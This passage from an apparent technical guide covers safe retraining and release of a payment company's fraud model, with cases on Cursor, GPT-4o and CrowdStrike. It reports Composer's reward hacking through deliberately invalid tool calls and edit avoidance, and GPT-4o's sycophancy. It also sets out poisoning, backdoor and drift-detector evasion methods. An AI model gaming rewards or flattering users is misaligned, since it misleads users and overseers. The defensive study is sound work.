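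*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends verifying the signature as late as possible, ideally just before the server loads the model into memory. The payment company should therefore verify an older model's signature again before rolling back to it.

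A training job will sign a model trained on poisoned data like any other, so a valid signature does not show that a model is good. But the signed record can also list the data and process that produced the model, and investigators tracing bad data can use the signature to check whether anyone has altered that record.

The company also has to protect the private key. If the nightly automation account can use it at any time, an intruder who takes over the account can sign a model of their own. A withdrawn model still carries a valid signature, so the server also needs a list of the versions it may load. All of this can run automatically, so it should barely affect the retraining schedule.

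### The release gate

*The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, sets out 28 tests and monitoring checks based on experience at Google. One is an automated check that approves or rejects each model before it handles real traffic. They warn that an average can hide serious damage, since accuracy might improve by 1 percent worldwide but fall by 50 percent in one country, often because part of the training data was lost or late. This could easily happen at the payment company if one card issuer's fraud notices were delayed. Breck and colleagues suggest separate limits for each important group of cases, such as an error rate that is below 5 percent and has risen by less than 1 percent since the last release.

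The gate should also count new mistakes separately. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip", and defines the negative flip rate as the share of tested cases that are negative flips. Suppose the old detector makes 10,000 mistakes on a million test payments, and the new one corrects 5,000 of them but makes 4,000 new ones. The error rate falls from 1.0 percent to 0.9, but the negative flip rate is 0.4 percent. Some of those 4,000 payments may come from good customers whom the company has never blocked before.

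A more accurate model can also be easier to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases where small, deliberate changes to an input fool the updated model but not the old one. The payment company could test for this by slightly changing the amounts and delivery addresses of known frauds and counting how many the new model still blocks.

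Developers should not be able to see or change the test data. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little about it, and a developer who adjusts each new model to the last result may end up with one that suits those particular test cases. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how much test data a team needs to rule this out. To measure the accuracy of H models to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that every measurement is that close, the team needs

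n = ln(H/δ) / (2ε²)

labelled cases if developers never see the results. If they see whether each model passed, there are 2^H possible sequences of results that could have influenced them, so 2^H replaces H in the formula.

The table applies this to a year of releases tested on the same dataset, with ε at one percentage point and δ at 0.01 percent.

| Releases tested | Labelled cases needed if developers see no results | If they see each pass or fail |
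|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58,000 | 88,000 |
| 52 | 66,000 | 226,000 |
| 365 | 76,000 | 1,311,000 |

In the worst case, daily testing needs about 30 percent more labels than monthly testing if the results stay hidden, but 15 times as many if developers see them. If a nightly job trains the same kind of model regardless of the last result, nobody can adapt the model to the test results, so the 30 percent figure is closer to what the job needs. If the job keeps trying after a failure until some model passes, each attempt counts as another test.

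The payment company would have to replace its test data during the year anyway, because fraud changes. Renggli and colleagues built an alarm that goes off when a team has used up a test set. Developers can then use the old set in their work.

### A fixed reference model

A gate that compares each model only with the previous one has the same weakness as a test on each day's data, because a large loss can pass in small steps. Suppose the payment company's detector catches 90 percent of the frauds in a test set, and the gate allows each release to catch up to 0.5 percentage points less than the one before. Twenty releases could each lose 0.5 points and pass, leaving a detector that catches only 80 percent. This would take 20 months with monthly releases but only 20 days with daily ones.

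The company can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with a fixed reference model. Suppose the reference catches 90 percent, and no release may fall more than 1 percentage point below it. The first release catches 89.5 percent and the second catches 89.0 percent, so both pass. The third candidate catches 88.5 percent, so the company rejects it.

Google's *Production ML systems* recommends comparing a new model with both the previous version and a fixed threshold. Comparing it with the previous version helps to reveal a sudden drop in quality, such as one caused by a bug, while the fixed threshold reveals a slow decline over many versions. Breck and colleagues advise a tight limit for sudden drops and a looser one for slow declines.

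The test set has to be large enough that chance variation is small compared with these limits. With 1,000 known frauds, the measured share would vary by about 0.9 points by chance, nearly as much as the 1-point limit. With 10,000, it would vary by about 0.3 points.

The reference model also goes out of date. If the company tests both models on recent payments, the reference's score will fall over time and the comparison will become easier to pass. Suppose drift has reduced the reference's score from 90 to 87 percent, but a fresh model could still reach 90. A candidate that catches 86 percent would pass despite being 4 points worse than it should be. To guard against this, the company can also set a fixed minimum for recent payments, such as 89 percent.

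A fixed minimum could block every new model if thieves invent a method that none of them can detect. Someone should then investigate and decide whether to lower the minimum, since lowering it automatically would bring back the original problem. Replacing the reference has a similar effect, because each new reference lets the detector lose another point. If the company replaces it every three months, the detector could lose 4 points a year without failing the test.

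### Running the new model unseen

A model can pass every test on stored data and still fail in service. For example, the live system might calculate an input differently from the training system, or the model might take longer than the 100 milliseconds available. The company can look for such faults by sending every live payment to both models and acting only on the old one's decision. Engineers call this a shadow run. It uses extra computing power but puts no customer at risk.

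A shadow run also shows immediately how often the old and new models disagree, because comparing their outputs requires no labels. If the new model would block twice as many payments as the old one, the company can investigate before any customer notices.

Finding out which model is better requires labels only for the payments on which the two models disagree. Renggli and colleagues use this to reduce the labelling work. If two models differ on no more than 10 percent of cases, about 2,200 labels per release are enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99 percent reliability. At five seconds a label, that takes three hours. Fraud investigators need much longer, and at five minutes a label the work would take about 180 hours, which is a lot for a daily release.

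Some disagreements are hard to settle, because most payments that the old model blocks never get a label. Like a back-test, a shadow run can't show how thieves will respond to the new model.

### Releasing to a small share of traffic

The company can then let the new model decide a small share of payments while the old one decides the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this a canary deployment. In its example, a faulty version fails on 20 percent of requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, so 1 percent of all requests fail. The payment company would have 10,000 failed payments a day instead of 200,000.

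The company should run the old and new models at the same time. If it switched all payments to the new model and compared this week with last week, it could mistake the effect of a holiday sale for an effect of the model. It should also send all of a card's payments to the same model. Otherwise, a thief whose payment fails could retry until it reached the more lenient model.

If the first group shows no problem, the company can extend the retrained model to, say, 25 percent of payments and then to all of them. But a four-day staged release would make the newest training data four days older for most payments, which would cost up to $800 a day at the rate of decay in the back-test.

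Google advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can affect each other's results and make a failure harder to understand. A team that follows this advice and releases a new model every day can't run each canary for a week.

Google also points out that releasing often puts fewer changes in each release, which makes a fault easier to reverse. This partly applies to daily retraining, but it helps little with a gradual decline.

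### How much evidence each release can provide

Suppose the old model decides 1.0 percent of payments wrongly and the new one 1.1 percent. The difference is small, but across a million payments it means 1,000 more mistakes a day. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each to detect a rise in the error rate from p₁ to p₂ is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

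The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real increase of that size (the power). The table gives the results for several increases. The last column assumes the new model receives 5 percent of the company's payments, or 50,000 a day.

| Rise in error rate | Cases needed per group | Time at 50,000 a day |
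|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 3.3 days |
| 1.0% to 1.2% | 43,000 | 20 hours |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 4 hours |
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 | 1 hour |

If the company releases a model every day, it can't run the first of these tests on each one, because the next model would arrive before the test finished. It would have time to detect a rise to 1.2 percent, but not a much smaller rise. The company could compare the new model's payments with all the others, rather than with a group of equal size, which would reduce the number the new model has to decide to about 89,000. That would still take almost two days. Giving the new model more traffic would be faster but would expose more customers to a bad release.

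Even these times are underestimates, because they count only the days needed to collect payments, and the labels can take up to three weeks longer to arrive. To decide sooner, the company has to rely on signals such as the share of payments blocked and the number of complaints, which may miss an increase in undetected fraud.

Fraud is also rare, so a canary gives little information about it. About 50 of the canary's 50,000 payments a day are fraudulent. Detecting a fall in the share of fraud caught from 90 to 89 percent would take about 14,700 frauds in each group, or nearly ten months of payments. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent would take about 200, or four days. The release gate is better for detecting small falls in the share of known frauds caught, because it can use thousands of stored examples at once.

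A shadow run needs fewer payments than a canary to compare two models, because both models score the same payments. Suppose the old model alone is right on 0.3 percent of payments and the new one alone on 0.2 percent. Detecting that difference takes about 39,000 payments, and only the roughly 200 on which the models disagree need labels. The company processes that many payments in an hour, but the labels still arrive late.

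More tests also produce more false alarms. With a 5 percent significance level, a model that is no worse than the old one has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing worse. Daily releases would therefore produce about nine false alarms a year, and monthly releases about one every three years. Engineers who get used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

A company that wants daily releases can still collect stronger evidence about their combined effect. For example, it could keep using last month's model for 5 percent of payments and compare the results with those of the daily models. After a few days, it would have enough cases to detect a small difference. The comparison would show whether daily retraining was still an improvement, but not which release caused any harm.

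### Rollback and recovery

When a new release appears to be causing harm, Google Cloud's release teams roll it back first and investigate afterwards, even if they only suspect an error. Google Cloud advises against attempting a quick repair, because hasty repairs often fail or make things worse.

Restoring the old model file may not be enough for a rollback. The company also needs the software, input calculations and score cut-off that the old model used. For example, if the new model came with a lower cut-off and that cut-off stays in place, the old model could block too many customers. The company should practise the whole rollback before it needs one.

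Frequent releases make a quick rollback cheaper, because the previous model is newer. According to the payment company's back-test, returning to yesterday's model would cost $200 a day, compared with $6,000 for one from 30 days ago. This advantage disappears if the company learns from late labels that a fault began 20 days ago, because it then needs a model at least that old, however often it releases. A company with daily releases should therefore keep several weeks of models.

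Rollback restores the old behaviour but leaves the poisoned data in storage. If the nightly retraining job keeps running, the next model will learn from the same records. The company has to pause automatic retraining, find the affected records, remove them and train a clean model. It should also remove them from the test data, or the release gate may reject the clean model for disagreeing with false labels.

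This is much easier if the company has kept good records. Breck and colleagues point out that someone responding to an incident may need to retrain the model on corrected data, which requires the exact code that produced the faulty model. They also recommend testing that when a user asks for their data to be deleted, the deletion reaches the training data and any model that learned from it. Their concern is privacy, but the company could use the same process to remove poisoned data.

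Deleting poisoned records does not repair a model that has already learned from them. If the company trains a new model from scratch each night, a clean training set is enough. If it updates the model incrementally, or starts each retraining run from the current model, there may be no practical way to remove the effects of the bad records. It then needs a saved version from before the first poisoned record, which it can update with the clean records collected since.

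The faulty model may also have distorted the data collected while it was in use. For example, if it wrongly blocked thousands of airline payments, their outcomes are missing. A new model will then have fewer genuine airline payments to learn from, even if the team removes the attacker's records.

### Cursor, GPT-4o and CrowdStrike

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, has one of the fastest release schedules that any company has described. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give responses that earn a high reward, and calculates the reward from how users respond to the current version. It then adjusts the model, runs evaluations to check that performance hasn't dropped significantly, and releases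 the new version if the results are good.

The speed has a technical purpose because feedback on one version is most useful for training that same version. Learning from an older version's responses makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error, and they don't measure how much any single five-hour release contributed.

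Jackson and colleagues also report two failures in which the model earned better rewards without doing better work. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a bad reward by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. Comparing each version with the previous one every five hours could miss such a decline, so a fixed reference would be useful.

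Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each such failure soon shows up and helps the company improve its training. This is plausible when users can see that the code does not work, but less so when they like the faulty behaviour. Attackers could also send false feedback.

OpenAI had that problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Several changes that had each looked good may together have caused this. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

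OpenAI's evaluations of the update on stored data had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the evaluation and user trial results. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured the same preferences more precisely.

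OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. The schedule was not especially fast, with five major updates in about a year, so a longer interval would not have prevented the failure. Expanding the release more slowly might have limited the number of people affected, but only if someone had been checking for sycophancy.

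The security company CrowdStrike had a much more sudden failure on 19 July 2024, though it involved no retrained model. CrowdStrike's software on customers' computers contains machine-learning models, but it also receives frequent files of detection rules, and one of these files caused the failure. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new rule needed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number of affected systems at more than 8 million.

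The fault had existed since February, but the earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The program that checked new rules also assumed that all 21 inputs were available. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released the July update partly because of the earlier tests and the success of the four previous releases. Even if each release had had an independent 50 percent risk of failure, all four would have succeeded about 6 percent of the time. These four provided no evidence about the faulty part, because none of them used it.

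CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The machine-learning models went through this slower process, but the rule files did not. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. It now releases rule files in stages too, with a waiting period after each stage, and lets customers decide when to receive them.

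CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing before they could download the corrected version, so people had to repair them by hand. After ten days, about 99 percent of the usual number were back online. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o on its own servers, and the payment company could do the same with its detector. A company that sends models to customers' devices may not be able to restore the old version this way, so it has more reason to release in stages.

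The payment company may have a quick way to bypass the release gate. Fraud teams often add emergency rules, such as blocking all cards from one bank, and may change a score cut-off within minutes. A mistake in either could stop as many genuine payments as a bad model. The company could still test an emergency rule for ten minutes on a small share of payments, such as 5 percent. At its volume, that would be about 350 payments, enough to reveal a rule that blocks nearly everyone.

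## Choosing the retraining interval and the trigger

A stricter release gate lowers the risk of each new model, but it costs money and makes the model's training data older. The payment company can express all these effects in dollars a day and look for the retraining interval with the lowest total.

### The daily cost of an interval

Suppose the company releases a model every T days, and training, testing and release together take L days. The deployed model's newest training data is then L + T/2 days old on average. If each day of age adds d dollars to the daily loss, staleness costs an average of d(L + T/2) dollars a day.

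Each run also costs c dollars in computing and staff time, and each release causes an expected harm of h dollars, which is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by its cost. Spreading both over T days gives a total daily cost of

d(L + T/2) + (c + h)/T.

A longer interval raises the cost of staleness and lowers the cost of releases. The total is lowest where its derivative, d/2 − (c + h)/T², is zero, which gives

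T = √(2(c + h)/d).

The delay L doesn't affect the choice of retraining interval because it adds the same loss to every schedule. A three-week wait for labels doesn't affect it either, as long as losses keep rising linearly.

The company's back-test gave d = $200. Suppose a run costs $900 (this figure and those that follow are invented). If the company ignores h, the best interval is √(1,800/200), or 3 days. Suppose each release also has a 0.5 percent chance of a failure that costs $1.8 million, so h is $9,000. The best interval becomes √(19,800/200), or about 10 days, and costs about $1,990 a day, compared with $3,600 a day for retraining every 3 days. These totals, and the others in this section, leave out the $200 a day that the original one-day delay costs on every schedule.

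The company could also adopt a stricter release gate. Suppose the gate cuts the chance of failure to 0.05 percent, adds $700 to each run and takes one more day. Then h falls to $900, c rises to $1,600, and the best interval is √(5,000/200), or 5 days, half the previous interval. The total, including $200 for the extra day of delay, is $1,200 a day, which is less than before.

| Interval | Ignoring harm from releases | 0.5% chance of failure | With the stricter gate |
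|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1,000 | $10,000 | $2,800 |
| 3 days | $600 | $3,600 | $1,333 |
| 5 days | $680 | $2,480 | $1,200 |
| 7 days | $829 | $2,114 | $1,257 |
| 10 days | $1,090 | $1,990 | $1,450 |
| 14 days | $1,464 | $2,107 | $1,779 |
| 30 days | $3,030 | $3,330 | $3,283 |

Most of the saving comes from the gate. With a 10-day interval, the gate reduces the cost from $1,990 to $1,450 a day, and shortening the interval to 5 days saves another $250 a day.

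Small departures from the best interval add little cost. Without the gate, retraining every 7 or 14 days costs only about 6 percent more than every 10 days, and an interval half or twice the best one costs 25 percent more. A team could therefore choose a weekly schedule because it is easy to staff. But an interval that is too short costs more than one that is too long by the same number of days. An interval 7 days too short adds about $1,600 a day, compared with about $300 for one 7 days too long.

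### Uncertain inputs

The expected harm h is the hardest figure to estimate. A company that has made 100 releases without a serious failure can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of one per release is below about 3 percent. If the chance were 3 percent, h would be $54,000 and the best interval would be 23 days. The company could narrow the range by counting near misses, such as bad models that a canary release caught.

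An average also treats one loss of $1.8 million the same as many small losses that add up to that amount. A company that could not survive the large loss should look at its chance of having one in a year. Without the gate, that chance is 46 percent with a 3-day interval and 17 percent with a 10-day interval. With the gate and a 5-day interval, it is about 4 percent.

When the slope d is close to zero, the formula gives a very long interval. Some retail forecasts seem to have a slope this small. On weekly sales data, Zanotti found that retraining monthly instead of weekly cut costs by almost 75 percent, with forecasts at least as good. He also suggests that the best frequency may differ between products and change over time, so a company with many models could calculate a separate interval for each.

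### Risks that do not depend on the number of releases

A daily risk that is the same however often the company retrains does not change the best interval. Suppose the company's permanent automation credential exposes it to an expected loss of $300 a day. This adds $300 to every row of the table, so the same interval still has the lowest total. Retraining less often would make the models older without reducing this risk.

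New fraud methods also arise at a steady rate, but retraining more often shortens the time that each one causes losses. The back-test already includes the losses from methods that appeared during the test period, so the company should not add them to d again.

The formula also assumes that h is the same for every interval, which may be wrong in either direction. A shorter interval may lower h, because the new model usually differs less from its predecessor and the next release may remove an unnoticed fault sooner. Suppose half of the $9,000 is fixed and the other half is proportional to the interval, at $450 per day. The proportional half adds $450 a day whatever the interval, so only the fixed half affects the best interval, which falls from 10 days to about 7.

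However, a team in a hurry may test less carefully. If h is $9,000 at a 10-day interval but doubles each time the interval halves, the best interval is about 12 days. Keeping the interval at 3 days would then cost $10,600 a day.

An attacker who moves the model a little with each release also adds to h. If an attack needs 11 releases, takes $99,000 from the company and starts again as soon as it succeeds, it costs the company an average of $9,000 a release. A slow schedule might stop such an attack, because drift or an investigator could undo the early steps. In that case h would again be higher for short intervals.

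### Retraining when the losses justify it

At the best interval, the extra loss accumulated since the last release equals the cost plus expected harm of a new one. If the model decays linearly, the accumulated loss after T days is dT²/2, and setting this equal to c + h gives the same formula. Instead of following a fixed schedule, the company could therefore track the accumulated loss and retrain whenever it reaches $9,900. That would normally take about 10 days, but only about 3 if a new fraud method made the extra daily loss grow by $2,000 each day instead of $200.

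Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested a trigger of this kind, along with one based on the current loss and one with a fixed interval. They set the limit by searching past data for the value that would have cost least. A fraud team would have trouble using the rule because fraud labels arrive late. If most labels take three weeks to arrive, the team would learn on about day 24 that it should have retrained on day 3.

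Regol and colleagues try to predict the losses. They fit a simple regression to the accuracy of past models, using the dates of the training and test data and measures of how much the data shifted. They use it to forecast the accuracy of the current model and of models not yet trained, then compare the total future cost of retraining now with that of waiting. To be cautious, they compare the 95th percentile of each total rather than the average.

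They express the price of retraining as a ratio, α, which is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. They also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If H periods lie ahead, and training on one more period of data never changes the error rate by more than g, the best schedule contains at most

H − √(α/g)

retrainings. For example, suppose a company is planning 12 months ahead, α is 0.9 and g is one percentage point. The limit is 12 − √90, or about 2.5, so the company should retrain no more than twice. If g were half a point, the limit would be below zero and the company should not retrain at all. Someone can do this calculation before building any trigger.

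Regol and colleagues tested their method on five real datasets and two artificial ones. Over a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest total cost on six of the seven. On the other, flight delays, one of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's triggers did slightly better. On electricity prices, the method retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. The best schedule, chosen with perfect knowledge of the future, would have retrained 5.6 times when the cost was low and never when it was high.

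ADWIN, a standard drift detector that compares the averages of older and newer values, triggered an average of one retraining in each case because it does not account for cost. A company that uses such a detector needs a separate rule for deciding whether an alarm justifies a release.

### A fixed schedule or a trigger

Dasari's August 2026 preprint compares a fixed schedule with two triggers in 3,933 simulated runs. One trigger fired when the recent error rate passed a limit, and the other was ADWIN applied to the model's errors. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. In the artificial data, the relation between inputs and labels changed halfway through, suddenly, gradually or back and forth every 1,000 steps.

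The next table gives the average accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate trigger | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error-rate trigger reacted to noise and used 66 to 77 percent of its retrainings before the change happened. With identical settings, it used all five retrainings before the change on two of the random streams and all five after it on a third. ADWIN had the opposite problem and often missed gradual drift because it was not sensitive enough. The triggers did better than a fixed schedule only on recurring drift, where a fixed schedule matches the switches only by luck, but that difference could have been due to chance.

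The fixed schedule also had the highest average accuracy on records of network intrusions and of loan defaults. On the intrusion data, it reached 88.4 percent after a sudden change, compared with 78.0 percent for the error-rate trigger and 61.8 percent for ADWIN. Dasari had only three versions of each real dataset, so these gaps are less certain than those in the artificial data.

Incremental updates made the choice of policy almost irrelevant. With them, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, compared with 44 of 54 when the model was frozen. By the time a policy triggered retraining, the small updates had already adapted the old model. But using these updates in place of retraining has a drawback, because they bypass the release gate.

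If the payment company added a four-day staged release to the two days that training and the stricter gate take, each run would last six days. On a 5-day schedule with no overlapping runs, it would then skip every second run, like Dasari's fixed schedule, and release a model every 10 days. When the delay in Dasari's tests went from short to long, the fixed schedule lost less than one percentage point after sudden or gradual drift, but ADWIN used only 23 percent of its retrainings under the long delay.

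The long delay raised the error-rate trigger's accuracy after a sudden change from 49.3 to 71.7 percent, because the wait between runs stopped it from using up all its retrainings on early false alarms. Dasari calls the delay an accidental rate limiter. A team could get the same benefit without slow releases by setting a minimum gap between triggered runs.

These experiments used a simple linear model, gave it every label immediately and included no attackers. Late labels would probably hurt the triggers more than a fixed schedule, which does not need labels to start a run. The cap on retrainings also made false alarms unusually harmful, because each one used up a run that was needed later, whereas a real company can usually pay for another.

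That may explain why Regol and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, ADWIN at its stricter setting had a lower total cost than Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's fixed-interval method on six of seven datasets. False alarms in these tests cost money but did not prevent later runs. The fixed interval may also have been a poor choice, since it came from a search of only a few past datasets. Neither study shows that a schedule or a trigger is better in general.

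An error-based trigger looks especially doubtful for fraud. Dasari tested ADWIN on a public set of card transactions, 3.5 percent of which were fraudulent, and in 51 of 54 settings false alarms triggered every retraining. Only 0.1 percent of the payment company's payments are fraudulent, so its error rate for fraud would probably be even noisier.

### Triggers that do not need labels

A company can avoid waiting for labels by monitoring the inputs or the model's scores. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested such monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift added. The monitoring detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only the relation between inputs and fraud changed, which is the kind of change that most clearly calls for retraining.

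Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own scores. If a model gives each of 100 payments a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, about 90 should be fraudulent. This works only while the scores remain correct. Solozobov warns that when the relation between inputs and labels changes, such estimates typically overstate the model's accuracy.

Fraudsters can also choose changes that are hard to measure. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, argues that a defence that waits to measure drift always lags behind an opponent who decides when to change. Retraining on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on measuring drift, but it can still come up to one interval late.

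### Forcing a retraining

A trigger gives outsiders some control over when the company retrains, because an attacker can force a run by sending records that look like a change in customers' behaviour. Without the stricter gate, if the payment company released a new model after every alarm and an attacker could cause one each day, its costs would rise from $1,990 to $10,000 a day. Of the $10,000, $9,000 is the expected harm from ordinary release failures, so the attacker would not need to poison any data.

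The timing of a retraining run could be worth more to the attacker than its expense. Someone who has just added poisoned payments could force a run before investigators correct the labels. An attacker who has published a malicious software package could force one before someone removes the package. As long as triggered runs follow the same rules as scheduled ones, a lock file would still keep the package out, and a hold period would still delay the payments' entry into the training data.

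Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two ways of faking drift. An attacker can alter scattered records, for example by flipping their labels, which usually does not set off an alarm but can slow the model's adaptation to a real change. An attacker can also send a consistent group of false records that resembles a new kind of customer or fraud. Such a group is harder to dismiss as noise and can cause a false alarm. It can also waste investigators' time, because systems that select unusual records for labelling will select these.

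Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams, flipping the labels of 5 to 25 percent of the records. At 5 or 10 percent, the classifiers that relied on the detectors became less accurate but remained usable. At higher rates, many came close to random guessing. Their own detector, which learns what normal data looks like and limits the influence of extreme records, showed no sharp decline even at 25 percent.

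The false labels also went into the classifiers' training data, so the tests do not show how much of the damage came from badly timed updates. An attacker would find it hard to falsify a quarter of the labels at a company with a million payments a day. *Online AutoML* notes that earlier research had studied attacks on drift detection separately from complete automated pipelines, so there is little evidence on how a false alarm affects the model that is eventually deployed.

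### Suppressing an alarm

An attacker may want the company to keep its old model, for example because they have found a gap in it. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows how real changes can escape detectors that compare two stretches of data.

Suppose the payment company compares the last seven days with the seven days before, and a fraud ring attacks every Monday and on no other day. Any seven-day stretch contains one Monday, so once the pattern is established, both stretches contain the same mix of payments and the detector raises no alarm. The first attack could still trigger one, unless the ring starts with so few payments that they don't stand out from normal variation.

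The weakness comes from the choice of dates, so a more sensitive statistical test does not remove it. In experiments on artificial data, Hinder and colleagues hid changes from several common arrangements, and the results matched their theory in all but one case. They caution that such attacks may be fragile in practice.

The same blind spot can be useful. Hinder and colleagues also looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows a weekly pattern. Their detector raised alarms about weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly detected the leak when it used one-week windows. The payment company has the same reason to use seven-day windows, since people shop differently at weekends, but those windows also make the fraud ring harder to detect.

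Adding a second detector with a different window reduces the problem. If one detector compares seven-day stretches and the other five-day stretches, both can miss a pattern only if it repeats every day. Comparing recent data with all earlier data also helps, because a repeating pattern no longer cancels out. Each extra detector adds false alarms, so the company might have an investigator review the second detector's alarms before starting a retraining run.

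*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, by Yang, Lie and Papernot, studies a drift detector that selects files for inspection instead of starting a retraining run. An analyst inspects the 500 most unusual new files and blocks any malware among them. The attacker therefore has to make malware look harmless to the classifier and keep it out of those 500.

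In the poisoning tests, the attacker tried to plant a clean-label backdoor by adding a pattern to harmless files. The owner then retrained both the classifier and the drift detector on these files. The attacker knew only a tenth of the original training data and designed the pattern using substitute models.

Adding more poisoned files usually helps an attacker against a classifier alone, but here it sometimes lowered the attacker's overall success. One of the detectors, CADE, compresses each file to a few numbers and measures how far it lies from the average file of its class. It must also be able to reconstruct the file from those numbers. As the number of poisoned files grew, CADE could not fit them all near the average harmless file and still tell them apart, so it learned to place files with the pattern further out. Malware carrying the pattern then looked unusual and was more likely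 to reach the analyst.

A company can't rely on this as a defence, because an attacker could use fewer poisoned files. The result also depends on the detector's design, though Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect with a second detector when it used the same kind of compression. According to the longer version of the paper, all the files added for retraining in the experiment were poisoned. A real company would add unpoisoned files too.

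### Limiting triggered runs

The payment company can combine a schedule with a trigger. It retrains every five days, and a drift alarm can add a run but cannot cancel or postpone one. Suppressing an alarm therefore cannot delay retraining beyond the schedule. Dasari suggests a similar combination for future research, so no one has yet tested how well it works.

A rate limit then reduces what an attacker gains from false alarms. For example, the company could allow two triggered releases in any 30 days and require at least two days between releases. With six scheduled releases in that time, an attacker could raise the total to eight at most, compared with 15 if only the two-day gap applied. The two false alarms would cost up to $5,000, counting the runs and the expected harm under the stricter gate.

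The company should save one of the two triggered releases for cases that an investigator has confirmed. Otherwise, a few false alarms early in the month could use up both before a real attack, as happened with the error-rate trigger in Dasari's simulations. The company could also let an alarm start training but not a release. A false alarm would then cost $1,600 for the run and its tests, without the expected harm of releasing another model.

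The limit should not apply to rollback. Returning to an earlier approved model is a way to end an incident, and an attacker should not be able to block it by setting off alarms.

### Emergency releases

Waiting for the next allowed release sometimes costs more than the risk of releasing early, and the company can work out in advance when it would. Skipping the stricter gate saves $700 and one day but raises the expected harm of the release from $900 to $9,000, so it is worthwhile only if one more day of the attack would cost more than $7,400.

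This assumes that the new model would stop the attack. If it had only a 50 percent chance of doing so, the threshold would be $14,800 a day. A rushed model may also be more dangerous than an ordinary one released without the gate. If its chance of causing a $1.8 million failure were 2 percent, the expected harm would be $36,000. Even if the model were certain to stop the attack, releasing it early would then be worthwhile only if the attack cost more than $34,400 a day.

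A temporary blocking rule is often better, because an investigator can write one after seeing a few frauds, while a model may need many labelled examples. The company could use the rule to limit losses while the new model goes through the full gate.

If it still needs an emergency release, the following rules would limit the danger:

- A person declares the emergency, using evidence such as confirmed fraud losses. A drift alarm alone is not enough, because an attacker could fake one to get a less tested model into service.
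- The model trains on data that has already passed the hold period, plus recent frauds that investigators have checked.
- Someone other than the person who requested the release approves it, using separate credentials.
- The company still verifies the model file, compares the model with the fixed reference and tries it on a small share of payments. It may shorten the long comparison on live traffic.
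- The previous model stays ready for immediate rollback.
- The emergency model expires after three days unless it has passed the full gate by then. If it expires, the company returns to the last approved model and keeps any blocking rules it still needs.

The company should also record each emergency release and which checks it skipped. If emergencies happen every month, either the regular interval is too long or people are using the exception to avoid the gate.

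## Retraining under rules for medical devices, high-risk AI and banks

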